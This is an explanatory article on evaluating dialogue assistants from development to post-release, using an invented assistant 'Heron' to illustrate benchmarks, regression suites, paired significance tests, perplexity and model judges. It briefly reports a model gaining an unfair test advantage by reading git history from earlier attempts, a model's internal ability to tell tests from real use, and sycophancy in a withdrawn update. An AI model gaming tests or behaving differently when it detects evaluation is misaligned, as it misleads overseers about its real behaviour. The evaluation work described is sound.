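# Evaluating a dialogue assistant during development, before release and after release

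## What evaluation must decide at each stage

A dialogue assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language to get a question answered, a text drafted or a task done. It is built on a large language model, which produces text piece by piece. The company that operates the assistant adds a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's first message), tools such as web search, safety filters and the screen where the user types. The company changes these parts often, and each time it has to find out whether the assistant got better or worse. Evaluation includes all the ways of finding out, from automatic tests run overnight to experiments on real users.

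### The path of one candidate

A new version starts as a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the remaining training steps for ChatGPT. Engineers fine-tune the pretrained model on ideal answers written by humans or existing models. Next, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. The rewards reflect correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight on each affects how the finished model behaves. Teams often test many small adjustments to this process separately and then combine them in a single model.

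During development, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The combined model is a candidate, a new version of the weights, system prompt or settings that may replace the live one. OpenAI runs tests and safety checks on a candidate, has experienced staff spend time talking to it, and gives it to a small number of users before releasing it to everyone.

Developers keep changing an assistant after release, and many of these changes don't alter the model's weights. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by updating its consumer app's system prompt, and left training fixes for future models.

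Heron is an invented example of an assistant. Each week, a million users hold four million conversations with it. The live version is Heron 6. Its makers are training a candidate, Heron 7, with reward signals that favour shorter answers and a warmer tone, and they have rewritten the system prompt to match.

### Three stages, three decisions

During development, Heron's team has to decide whether to keep a training change. Before release, it has to decide whether the candidate should replace Heron 6. After release, it has to decide every day whether to leave the new version running, and it usually does so by taking no action.

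The development decision comes up constantly, so the evidence for it has to be cheap and quick. It can also be somewhat unreliable. Suppose the team tries twenty changes, all of them worthless, with a test that wrongly approves a worthless change 5% of the time. On average it will keep one. That costs some training time, and later tests on the combined model give the team another chance to notice. (Testing changes singly has its own weakness: OpenAI suspects that changes which each looked beneficial combined badly in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.)

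A wrong decision to release affects a million people, so at this stage it makes sense to wait longer, pay more and require test conditions closer to real use. Teams often write the requirements as release gates, conditions that a candidate must meet before it goes to all users. The test must also be large enough to include rare faults. If Heron 7 has a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand, full release will produce about 4,000 bad conversations a week. A set of 500 test conversations has a 61% chance of containing no instance of the fault (0.999 to the power of 500), even if the set mirrors real use exactly. A week's trial on 1% of users would contain about forty instances, which somebody would still have to notice.

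Live trials are scarce, however. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Meta in which each engagement result takes seven days and a typical experiment settles only a handful of the comparisons teams want. Engineers there use an offline score to choose which checkpoints and system prompts to test in live trials.

After release, the data come from real use, but the team can usually no longer compare users who have the new model with users who don't. Once everybody has Heron 7, a fall in ratings could come from the model, a wave of new users, or the start of the school year. Speed also matters again, because a missed fault does harm every day, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary repair or a return to the old version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours in 2025.

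### Two published schemes

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, applies the common three-part scheme to a dialogue assistant. During development, Roitman recommends running standard benchmarks every night and using automatic metrics: perplexity (how poorly the model predicts unseen text), ROUGE (how far a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary) and pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds). Before release, the team runs a human preference study, in which people choose between answers from the new model and the previous one, ideally without knowing which is which. The team also uses a model judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers, to compare the models on many more prompts. After release, the team tracks satisfaction scores and task completion, and watches for distribution shift, a change in what users ask.

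The order of the stages reflects a trade-off between reproducibility and validity. Roitman separates intrinsic evaluation, which measures the output in isolation, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures the effect on a real task. Roitman rates rule-based automatic tests as perfectly reproducible but low to medium in validity, and experiments on real use as very high in validity but low in reproducibility.

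Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides the work among six methods:

- Automated tests run before launch and again on every change to the system or upgrade of the model.
- Production monitoring starts after launch.
- A/B tests, which assign users at random to the current version or the candidate, check significant changes once there is enough traffic.
- User feedback needs constant sorting.
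- Staff read a sample of transcripts every week.
- Systematic human studies, with trained raters, are for calibrating model judges and for outputs so subjective that human consensus has to serve as the standard.

The two sources agree on much of this, but Anthropic separates the stages less sharply. Once the assistant reliably passes a test of a new ability, that test can "graduate" into the regression suite, a fixed set of tasks the assistant already handles. The suite runs continuously to show when something has broken. Roitman's scheme does not include a live experiment between the human study and full release, although Roitman rates such experiments highly elsewhere.

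The larger disagreement is over human studies. Roitman treats them as a regular step before release and uses the model judge to increase the number of evaluations. Anthropic would run them much less often, mainly to check that the judge can be trusted. *Evaluation and Continual Improvement for an Enterprise AI Assistant*, by Maharaj, Qian and colleagues at Adobe (2024), puts human evaluation ahead of automated evaluation. Non-experts label large numbers of masked conversations from the live product, specialists analyse the errors, and the resulting judgements help to decide which automatic metrics are meaningful.

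The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic is writing about agents in general, many of which do things that a program can verify, such as issuing a refund. Heron 7's warmer tone has no correct answer to check against, so Anthropic's exception for subjective outputs would cover it, along with much else that a dialogue assistant does. Adobe's experience also shows that asking people can mean different methods, because raters who judge correctness and users who judge usefulness can disagree and both be right. An early version of its assistant had an error rate above 50% by the team's own measure, yet users in surveys and feedback sessions did not seem to think it was that bad. The team concluded that users tolerate some errors far better than others, and began to grade errors by severity.

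### Offline and online evaluation

Offline evaluation is any test in which no real user sees the candidate's answers. Online evaluation is any measurement taken while real users talk to the candidate. A human preference study is therefore offline, since the raters judge the answers but do not rely on them. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) groups shadow runs with canary releases, but a shadow run is offline because the candidate answers real requests without users seeing the answers. A canary release is online because a small share of users do see them, while the team stands ready to switch back.

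*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which offline tests catch known kinds of failure before deployment and online measurement finds unanticipated ones. This is roughly right, but it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest, but a test cannot easily show how a model behaves when it does not detect a test.

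Offline scores stand in for outcomes that can be measured only once the assistant is in production, such as engagement, satisfaction and retention, which Maharaj and colleagues call "lag measures". Until then, a team has to rely on "lead measures" such as correctness. The Adobe team did so on the assumption that a more correct assistant would lead to better outcomes later. An early measurement's predictive validity is how well it predicts the later outcome, and this can differ between scores from the same test. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which compares code review tools, reports a correlation of 0.69 between offline and online precision (the share of a tool's remarks that are valid), but −0.05 for F1, which combines precision with the share of real problems found. These figures don't carry over to conversation, but it is probably still a mistake to treat a dialogue assistant's offline scores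 as interchangeable.

### What receives the score

A score can apply to a single answer, to a turn (an answer judged together with the conversation before it), to a whole conversation or to a user. Some qualities exist at only one of these levels. *FACE* (2025), an automatic evaluator for assistants that help people find things, scores relevance for each turn but task completion only for the whole conversation, because completion depends on whether the user finally accepts a suggestion.

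Changing the unit of evaluation, for example from answers to conversations, changes the success rate, sometimes by a lot. If 98% of Heron 7's answers are acceptable and errors are independent, only about 82% of ten-turn conversations will have no bad answers (0.98 to the power of 10). Errors in real conversations are rarely independent. One misunderstanding can spoil the next five answers, which concentrates bad answers in fewer conversations, so evaluators have to count the conversations without bad answers directly.

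Counting by conversation and counting by user can give opposite results. Suppose ten of a hundred Heron users hold 22 conversations a week each and the other ninety hold two. If Heron 7 is better for the heavy users and worse for everyone else, it wins in 220 of 400 conversations, or 55%, but loses for 90% of users. Voluntary ratings can be even more skewed. At Adobe, about 30% of all early feedback came from one user. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that the effect of tailoring an evaluation to the user's profile can disappear in a population average, so it recommends reporting results by subgroup. It also found that a generic adaptation, such as shorter answers, can make people like the assistant less.

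Evaluators must also decide whether to score the model or the whole product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a clear example. The company sent the model clearly harmful requests in seven languages and measured the share of answers that did not facilitate the harm, once with no system prompt and once with the near-final prompt of its consumer app, claude.ai.

| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
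|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Fable 5.1 is the worse of the two without a system prompt and the better in the app, where its failure rate falls from 5.33% to 0.47% with identical weights. The prompt also slightly increases refusals of harmless requests, from zero to 0.34%. Even the app figures leave out further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Both results matter because a developer who builds on the model without a system prompt gets something close to the first result, while an ordinary app user gets something closer to the second.

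Evaluation must also cover the interface. Adobe's team added a classifier to reject out-of-scope questions, but it wrongly rejected some legitimate ones. The team could not improve the classifier quickly, so they let users override it, and people were no longer stuck when it made a mistake. A test of the model alone would not have shown this improvement. Similarly, Heron's nightly tests on bare checkpoints can guide training, but the release decision should be based on tests that include the rewritten system prompt.

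Estimates of how long each method takes vary, most of all for A/B tests. Anthropic says these take days or weeks, while Li and colleagues give a fixed seven days. Roitman says months, but groups A/B tests with measures of business effect, such as whether fewer customer complaints need escalating.

| Method | Stage | Question answered | Time to a result | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
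| Benchmarks and regression suites | Development, then after every change | Did a known ability improve or break? | Overnight or faster | Failures for which nobody wrote a test |
| Model judge | Development and before release | Which answer does the judge prefer? | Fast | Differences between the judge's taste and people's |
| Human preference study | Before release | Which version do people prefer? | Days with crowd workers, weeks with experts | Effects that appear only when people bring their own problems, or over time |
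| Hands-on expert testing | Before release | Does anything seem wrong that no metric covers? | Depends on staff time | Whatever the testers are not looking for |
| A/B test | Before full release | Does the candidate change what users do and how they rate it? | Usually days or weeks | Why a number moved, and harms that users enjoy |
| Production monitoring | After release | Has behaviour or use changed? | Continuous, but only once users have met the fault | Faults that leave no trace in the metrics |
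| User feedback | After release | What bothers people enough to report? | Continuous | The many users who report nothing |
| Transcript review | Any stage with conversations to read | What went wrong, and how? | Weekly samples | Rare faults outside the sample |

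## Nightly benchmarks and regression suites

The Heron 7 team saves a new checkpoint every day during training and has no time to read hundreds of answers from each one, so an automated nightly run does the first check. It gives the newest checkpoint a fixed set of questions, scores the answers and compares the scores with the previous night's. Most of the questions come from benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that each have their own scoring rule.

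### What happens in a nightly run

1. The program loads a frozen configuration. This fixes the questions, the system prompt, the tools, how randomly the model picks its words and how long it may reason.
2. It puts each question to the checkpoint and stores the answer. Often it collects several answers, because the same model can answer the same question differently on each try.
3. A grader marks every answer.
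4. The program compares the marks with last night's, question by question.
5. If a difference passes a threshold that the team chose in advance, the program alerts an engineer.

The configuration has to stay fixed because a change in settings can look like a change in the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on tasks that people find easy. On their strictest measure, it scored 63.1% at low reasoning effort and 80.5% at high. Data left over from earlier runs can also distort a score. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of changes to the code) from previous attempts, so the company advises starting every attempt in a clean environment.

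The simplest grader is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals the stored one. It suits MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. For code, the grader can run what the model wrote and check the results, as HumanEval does with 164 short Python problems.

Reference overlap, the idea behind ROUGE, is a poor test of whether an answer is true. If the reference is "The library closes at six", the wrong answer "The library closes at nine" scores 80% because it contains four of the five reference words, while the correct answer "It shuts at 6 p.m." scores 20%. A model judge or a person still has to assess Heron 7's warmer tone.

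### At least one success, or success every time

Suppose a model gets a question right with probability p on each independent try. Two measures describe what happens over k tries:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one try succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k tries succeed

If each try has a 75% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds (pass@3) is 98%, but the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is only 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect reliable behaviour every time. Most people who ask Heron a question read one answer, so pass@1 describes a single visit. Someone who asks Heron for the same kind of help every morning cares more about pass^k.

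A team can't calculate pass^k from a benchmark's average score. If the assistant has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, pass^3 is 42%. If it always answers half the questions correctly and answers the other half correctly 50% of the time, the average is still 75%, but pass^3 is 56%. The program therefore has to estimate pass^k for each question and then average the estimates. If c of n stored answers to a question are right, the usual estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five right answers out of six, the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

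Kelly and colleagues applied these measures to 18 models. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one task and three close variants. They collected six answers per prompt and estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of a family's four prompts four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
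| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all sixteen must succeed. The gap inevitably widens somewhat when one mistake fails a whole family, but models also make different kinds of mistakes. Over four tries at a single prompt, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at least once 97.9% of the time and every time 97.5% of the time, so nearly all its failures are repeatable. The same figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are 83.6% and 52.6%, so many of its failures are intermittent. A nightly run with one try per question will find a repeatable failure if the suite contains the right question, but will often miss an intermittent one.

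These results are less informative about ordinary chat than the benchmark's name might suggest. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it, so failures are more common than on easy questions in general. Each test is a single turn with no system prompt, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images. On text-only families, the nine best models got all sixteen right 83% to 97% of the time. A single human rater answered 90.8% of the original tasks correctly.

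### Capability suites and regression suites

A capability suite contains tasks that the assistant can't yet do reliably. Anthropic advises starting it at a low pass rate to leave room for improvement. A rise from 30% to 40% on this suite is progress. In a regression suite, the assistant should pass almost every task, so a fall from 99% to 95% probably means that something broke.

Neither kind has to be large at the start. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, reasoning that early changes tend to have large effects. A set this small stops working as an assistant matures. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 80%, the standard error of a score (the typical size of its chance variation) is 5.7 percentage points, so a two-point decline would be lost in chance variation.

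A suite also needs both cases where a behaviour is wanted and cases where it isn't. When Anthropic's staff built tests for web search in Claude.ai, they included questions that called for a search, such as the weather, and questions to answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Tests of only the first kind would have rewarded a model that searched for almost everything. Heron's team faces the same problem with its reward for short answers. If every test in the suite rewards brevity, a checkpoint that gives a two-line answer to a request for a detailed lease agreement will look like an improvement.

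The main nuisance with regression suites is false alarms. Suppose Heron's suite has 200 tasks and the assistant passes each one 99.5% of the time. The chance that it passes all of them on a given night is 0.995^200, or 37%, so on most nights at least one task fails even though nothing has changed. The team could rerun each failed task three times and raise the alarm only if it fails at least twice more. A task that now fails 80% of the time will fail at least two of the three reruns in 90% of cases, while a healthy task almost never will. This rule rarely catches a task whose success rate has slipped from 99.5% to 90%. To detect that, the team has to combine results from many nights.

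For a conversational product, the suite can consist of recorded conversations. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Adobe replays queries and conversations from production before it launches a new function. Automatic checks test for regressions, and human annotators concentrate on places where a response or one of the system's internal decisions has changed. Answers that stayed the same need no new label, which saves the annotators a lot of reading.

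### When a difference between checkpoints is real

Suppose last night's checkpoint answered 80.0% of 1,000 questions correctly and tonight's answered 81.5%. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.815 × 0.185/1,000), or about 1.76 percentage points. The gain would then be 0.85 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96, which chance alone exceeds only 5% of the time.

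This calculation loses information by ignoring that both checkpoints answered the same questions. Suppose 45 answers turned from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong. The other 925 got the same mark both times, so they don't help to show which checkpoint is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 75 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way. The paired test (McNemar's test) gives z = (45 − 30)/√(45 + 30), or about 1.7. That is much stronger evidence than 0.85, though still short of 1.96.

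The same change in the average can be convincing or worthless, depending on how many answers changed:

| Turned right | Turned wrong | Change in average | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | +1.5 points | 3.0 |
| 45 | 30 | +1.5 points | 1.7 |
| 163 | 148 | +1.5 points | 0.85 |
| 60 | 60 | None | 0 |

The third row, with about 311 changed answers, reflects the implicit assumption in the independent calculation that the two checkpoints' mistakes are unrelated. With 75 changes per thousand questions, a team needs about 2,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.5 points.

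The last row is dangerous for a team that watches only averages. Sixty answers that used to be right are now wrong, but the score has not moved because sixty others became right. If the questions mirrored Heron's traffic, with one question per conversation, the new failures would affect 240,000 conversations a week. They may also have something in common. For example, twelve might concern doses of medicine, because the reward for brevity taught the model to leave out the maximum daily amount, while the sixty gains are scattered over trivia. A nightly report should therefore list the answers that turned wrong and group them by topic.

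Some of the failures on that list will be noise. A question that a model answers correctly half the time will switch between pass and fail in half of all reruns, even with no training in between. The program should rerun each newly failed question several more times on both checkpoints before anyone investigates.

False alarms also become more common as the number of tests grows. If Heron's team runs 20 independent benchmarks and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a night is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Engineers who get false alarms on most nights will soon ignore the alerts. The team could test each benchmark at the 0.25% level instead, which lowers the nightly chance to about 5% but raises the required z from 1.96 to about 3.0, so the tests miss more real faults. Or it could keep the 5% level and repeat any alarming test on a second, separate set of questions.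 A false alarm then has to occur twice, and the nightly chance is again about 5%. The second method needs more questions but loses less sensitivity.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. A loss of 0.2 points a night will not trigger any alarm, but it adds up to three points after fifteen nights. The team should also compare every checkpoint with a fixed one, and Heron 6 is the obvious choice because Heron 7 has to beat it.

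Even a significant paired result shows only that two particular checkpoints differ. Scores fluctuate during training, so tomorrow's checkpoint may lose the gain. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this fluctuation in small models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points, which is wider than a gain of 1.5 points.

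They compared this noise with what they called signal, the ability of a benchmark to spread models apart:

- Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average.

If models score between 40% and 50% with an average of 45%, and one model's late checkpoints vary around 45% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 11. Decision accuracy is how often a benchmark ranks two small models in the same order as two large models trained on the same data, and a coin toss would score 50%. The signal-to-noise ratio predicted decision accuracy with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

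There are easy ways to improve the ratio. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints, instead of using only the last one, raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping questions can also help. A subset of 16 MMLU subjects gave a better ratio and more accurate decisions than the full set.

Heineman and colleagues studied models in pretraining, and the decisions they considered were mostly about training data. Heron 7 is at a later stage, where reward signals shape its answers, and its scores may vary more or less than theirs did. The team can measure the noise in Heron 7's scores with almost no extra work, since it already has the scores of the last ten checkpoints.

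### Saturation, leakage and faulty graders

A benchmark is saturated when models pass nearly every item that can be passed. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduced the harder test Humanity's Last Exam, reports that current models score above 90% on MMLU. HellaSwag and HumanEval have been saturated for some time. OpenAI reported 95.3% on HellaSwag for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic reported 92.0% on HumanEval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

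When scores are near the maximum, large improvements look small. A rise from 96% to 98% halves the number of errors, but on HumanEval it means solving only about three more problems. A saturated test can also miss an improvement entirely. Anthropic reports that the code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-attempt coding tests did not capture gains on longer, more complex tasks. For Heron, the three old benchmarks can still show that a checkpoint has broken, but they are close to useless for choosing between two good checkpoints, and none of them contains a conversation.

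Leakage occurs when test questions, or close copies, get into the training data. If a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has memorised a fifth of the benchmark, it will score about 76%. The extra six points don't reflect any ability to answer new questions. Leakage is especially misleading in nightly comparisons, because a new batch of training text can cause a sudden jump in the score that looks like learning. The usual defence is to keep questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and withheld the other 432.

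A team can overfit to its own benchmark even if the questions are secret. Suppose Heron's engineers pick the best of twenty equally good checkpoints on a 1,000-question benchmark, and any two of them differ on 75 answers. The winner will score about 1.1 points above the group's average by luck alone. Maharaj and colleagues explain that Adobe handles this by splitting labelled production data into a development set, which teams may use freely, and a holdout set, which they use only for a final evaluation before launch. Adobe refreshes both sets every quarter, so comparisons stay stable for a few months and the questions still reflect changes in what customers ask.

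Faulty graders can do more damage than either problem. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that random elements made some tasks impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and Anthropic switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which the model acts. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed.

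A fault of this kind can penalise some models more than others, and so reverse their ranking. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation group METR whose instructions were to reach a stated score, but whose grader required models to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions failed, while those that ignored them did better. Heron's team could easily have a similar problem. If the team's grader takes the last line of a reply as the answer, and Heron 7 has learned to finish with a friendly remark, the grader will mark correct arithmetic answers wrong and the nightly arithmetic score will collapse.

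To find such faults, Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, to prove that the grader accepts a correct answer, and reading transcripts of failures. If a strong model fails a task in all of a hundred tries, the task is more likely broken than hard. Checking successes is also useful, because a grader can accept wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues had a second model re-examine the answers that their automatic grader had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. This suggests that the grader rarely rejected correct answers, but the audit did not check for wrong answers that it had accepted.

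### Perplexity and conversation

Perplexity needs no grader at all. The model reads a text that was not in its training data and, at each token (a word or piece of a word), assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that this loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, not whether it succeeds at a task.

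The probability a model gives to the correct answer is valuable early in development because it changes very smoothly. A small model may get every problem in a maths test wrong, so its accuracy stays at zero, while the probability it gives to the correct solutions rises steadily. Heineman and colleagues replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. They then used models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with a billion.

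| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |

On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the usual score was no better than chance. The switch did not help on every test, and on SQuAD, a reading test, it made forecasts of a larger model's score considerably worse.

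In 2020, perplexity seemed to track the quality of a conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, by Adiwardana and colleagues at Google, presented Meena, a chatbot trained on public social media conversations. Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the context, and the researchers averaged the two percentages. Versions of Meena with lower perplexity tended to have higher averages. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72%, compared with 86% for people.

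In the same paper, the full version of Meena reached 79% with the help of a filter on its replies and better settings for choosing words. Neither changes the model's perplexity, so perplexity can miss some improvements. The correlation also came from versions of one chatbot, built in much the same way and trained on conversation, so it might not hold across assistants that went through different later training.

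OpenAI revived the idea on a larger scale in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. The post gives log-perplexity for 13 of OpenAI's base models (models before fine-tuning) on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. These rates correspond to annual falls in perplexity of about 2% and 14%.

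Raschka finds it fascinating how well the measure still correlates with perceived performance. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to a long period when it did not. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar figures, although almost three years separate them. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from the shift to models that reason before answering. This observation is more relevant to developers of a dialogue assistant, because a base model learns to converse during post-training. The sample is also code, so the data can't show whether better prediction improves conversation.

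Thezvi also points out that differences in how models split text into tokens change their scores, which distorts comparisons between companies. Measuring per byte removes this distortion, but not the effect of different training data.

For Heron, perplexity is useful during the base model's pretraining, when a sudden rise is an early sign that a training run has gone wrong. It can't help with the choices that distinguish Heron 7 from Heron 6. The base model's perplexity is the same whichever system prompt the team writes. Reward training moves the model away from imitating typical text and towards answers that receive high rewards, so its perplexity on ordinary text may well get worse even as its answers improve.

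## Model judges and simulated users

A benchmark program can compare numbers or run code, but many requests to Heron have no single right answer. Dropbox had this problem with Dash, its assistant for finding and summarising work documents. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025), in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*, report that some answers got high ROUGE scores but did not cite their source, and that others got high scores for similarity of meaning but contained invented file names. Dropbox therefore had a language model read and grade the answers.

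### How a model judge grades

A judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of the qualities it should grade. Dropbox's judge receives the user's question, the answer, the source documents and sometimes a reference answer. Its rubric includes questions like these:

- Does the answer directly address the question?
- Do the documents support every factual claim?
- Is the answer clear, well formatted and consistent in tone?

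In a sample verdict, the judge gives an answer 4 for factual accuracy, 1 for citations, 5 for clarity and 4 for formatting, with the explanation that the answer was mostly accurate but cited a source that was not among the documents. The average, 3.5, is high enough to hide the bad citation. Dropbox avoids this by blocking a change to the product when a citation is missing, while scores for tone only go to a dashboard.

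Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when there isn't enough information to decide. Heron's team could use one judge for warmth and another for accuracy, so that an answer's warmth is less likely to raise its accuracy score.

In pairwise grading, where the judge picks the better of two answers, models often favour an answer because of its position, so the program asks twice and swaps the order. If the judge picks Heron 7 both times, Heron 7 wins. If it picks whichever answer is shown first both times, the program records a tie. Without the swap, if a judge picked the first of two equally good answers 62.5% of the time and Heron 7 always came second, Heron 7's win rate would be 37.5% rather than 50%.

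### Checking the judge against people

Suppose a person and a judge each mark the same 100 Heron answers as acceptable or faulty.

| | Person: acceptable | Person: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge: faulty | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, so raw agreement is 85%. But a judge that accepted everything would also reach 85%, because the person accepted 85 answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

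κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned the same number of each label at random. In the example, p_e = 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, so κ = (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that accepts everything gets 0, and the judge in the table does only somewhat better because it catches five of the fifteen faulty answers.

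*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, in which experts chose between pairs of answers, and JudgeBench, in which one answer is objectively correct. In the table below, position bias is how far one position's share of wins differs from 50%.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
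|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 points |

The judges perform almost equally well on MT-Bench but very differently on JudgeBench, where Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth place to twentieth. A judge whose ratings match people's preferences may still be poor at detecting wrong answers, so Heron's team should check its accuracy judge and its warmth judge on different labelled sets.

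Chance can't explain all of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties. If kappa includes those pairs, as seems likely, much of the gap comes from judges that picked a winner where people saw a tie. This would matter for Heron, because two versions of one assistant often give equally good answers.

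### Position, length and the judge's own family

Swapping the order of the two responses reveals a judge's position bias, but rerunning the judge in the same order does not. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a reliability of 0.99 across reruns, but also the most biased by position. Among the 16 judges tested with swapped orders, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs.

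Studies disagree on whether model judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.011 for every judge) between an answer's extra length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. The difference may come from the test material. MT-Bench pairs differ in quality as well as length, whereas *Judging the Judges* included answers padded with filler. When one answer had been cut short, all five judges correctly preferred the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

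A judge's bias toward longer answers matters here because Heron is rewarded for short ones. The team can measure the bias by padding 200 of Heron 6's answers with filler and having the judge compare each padded answer with the original. If the padded versions win more than half the time, the judge will probably underrate Heron 7.

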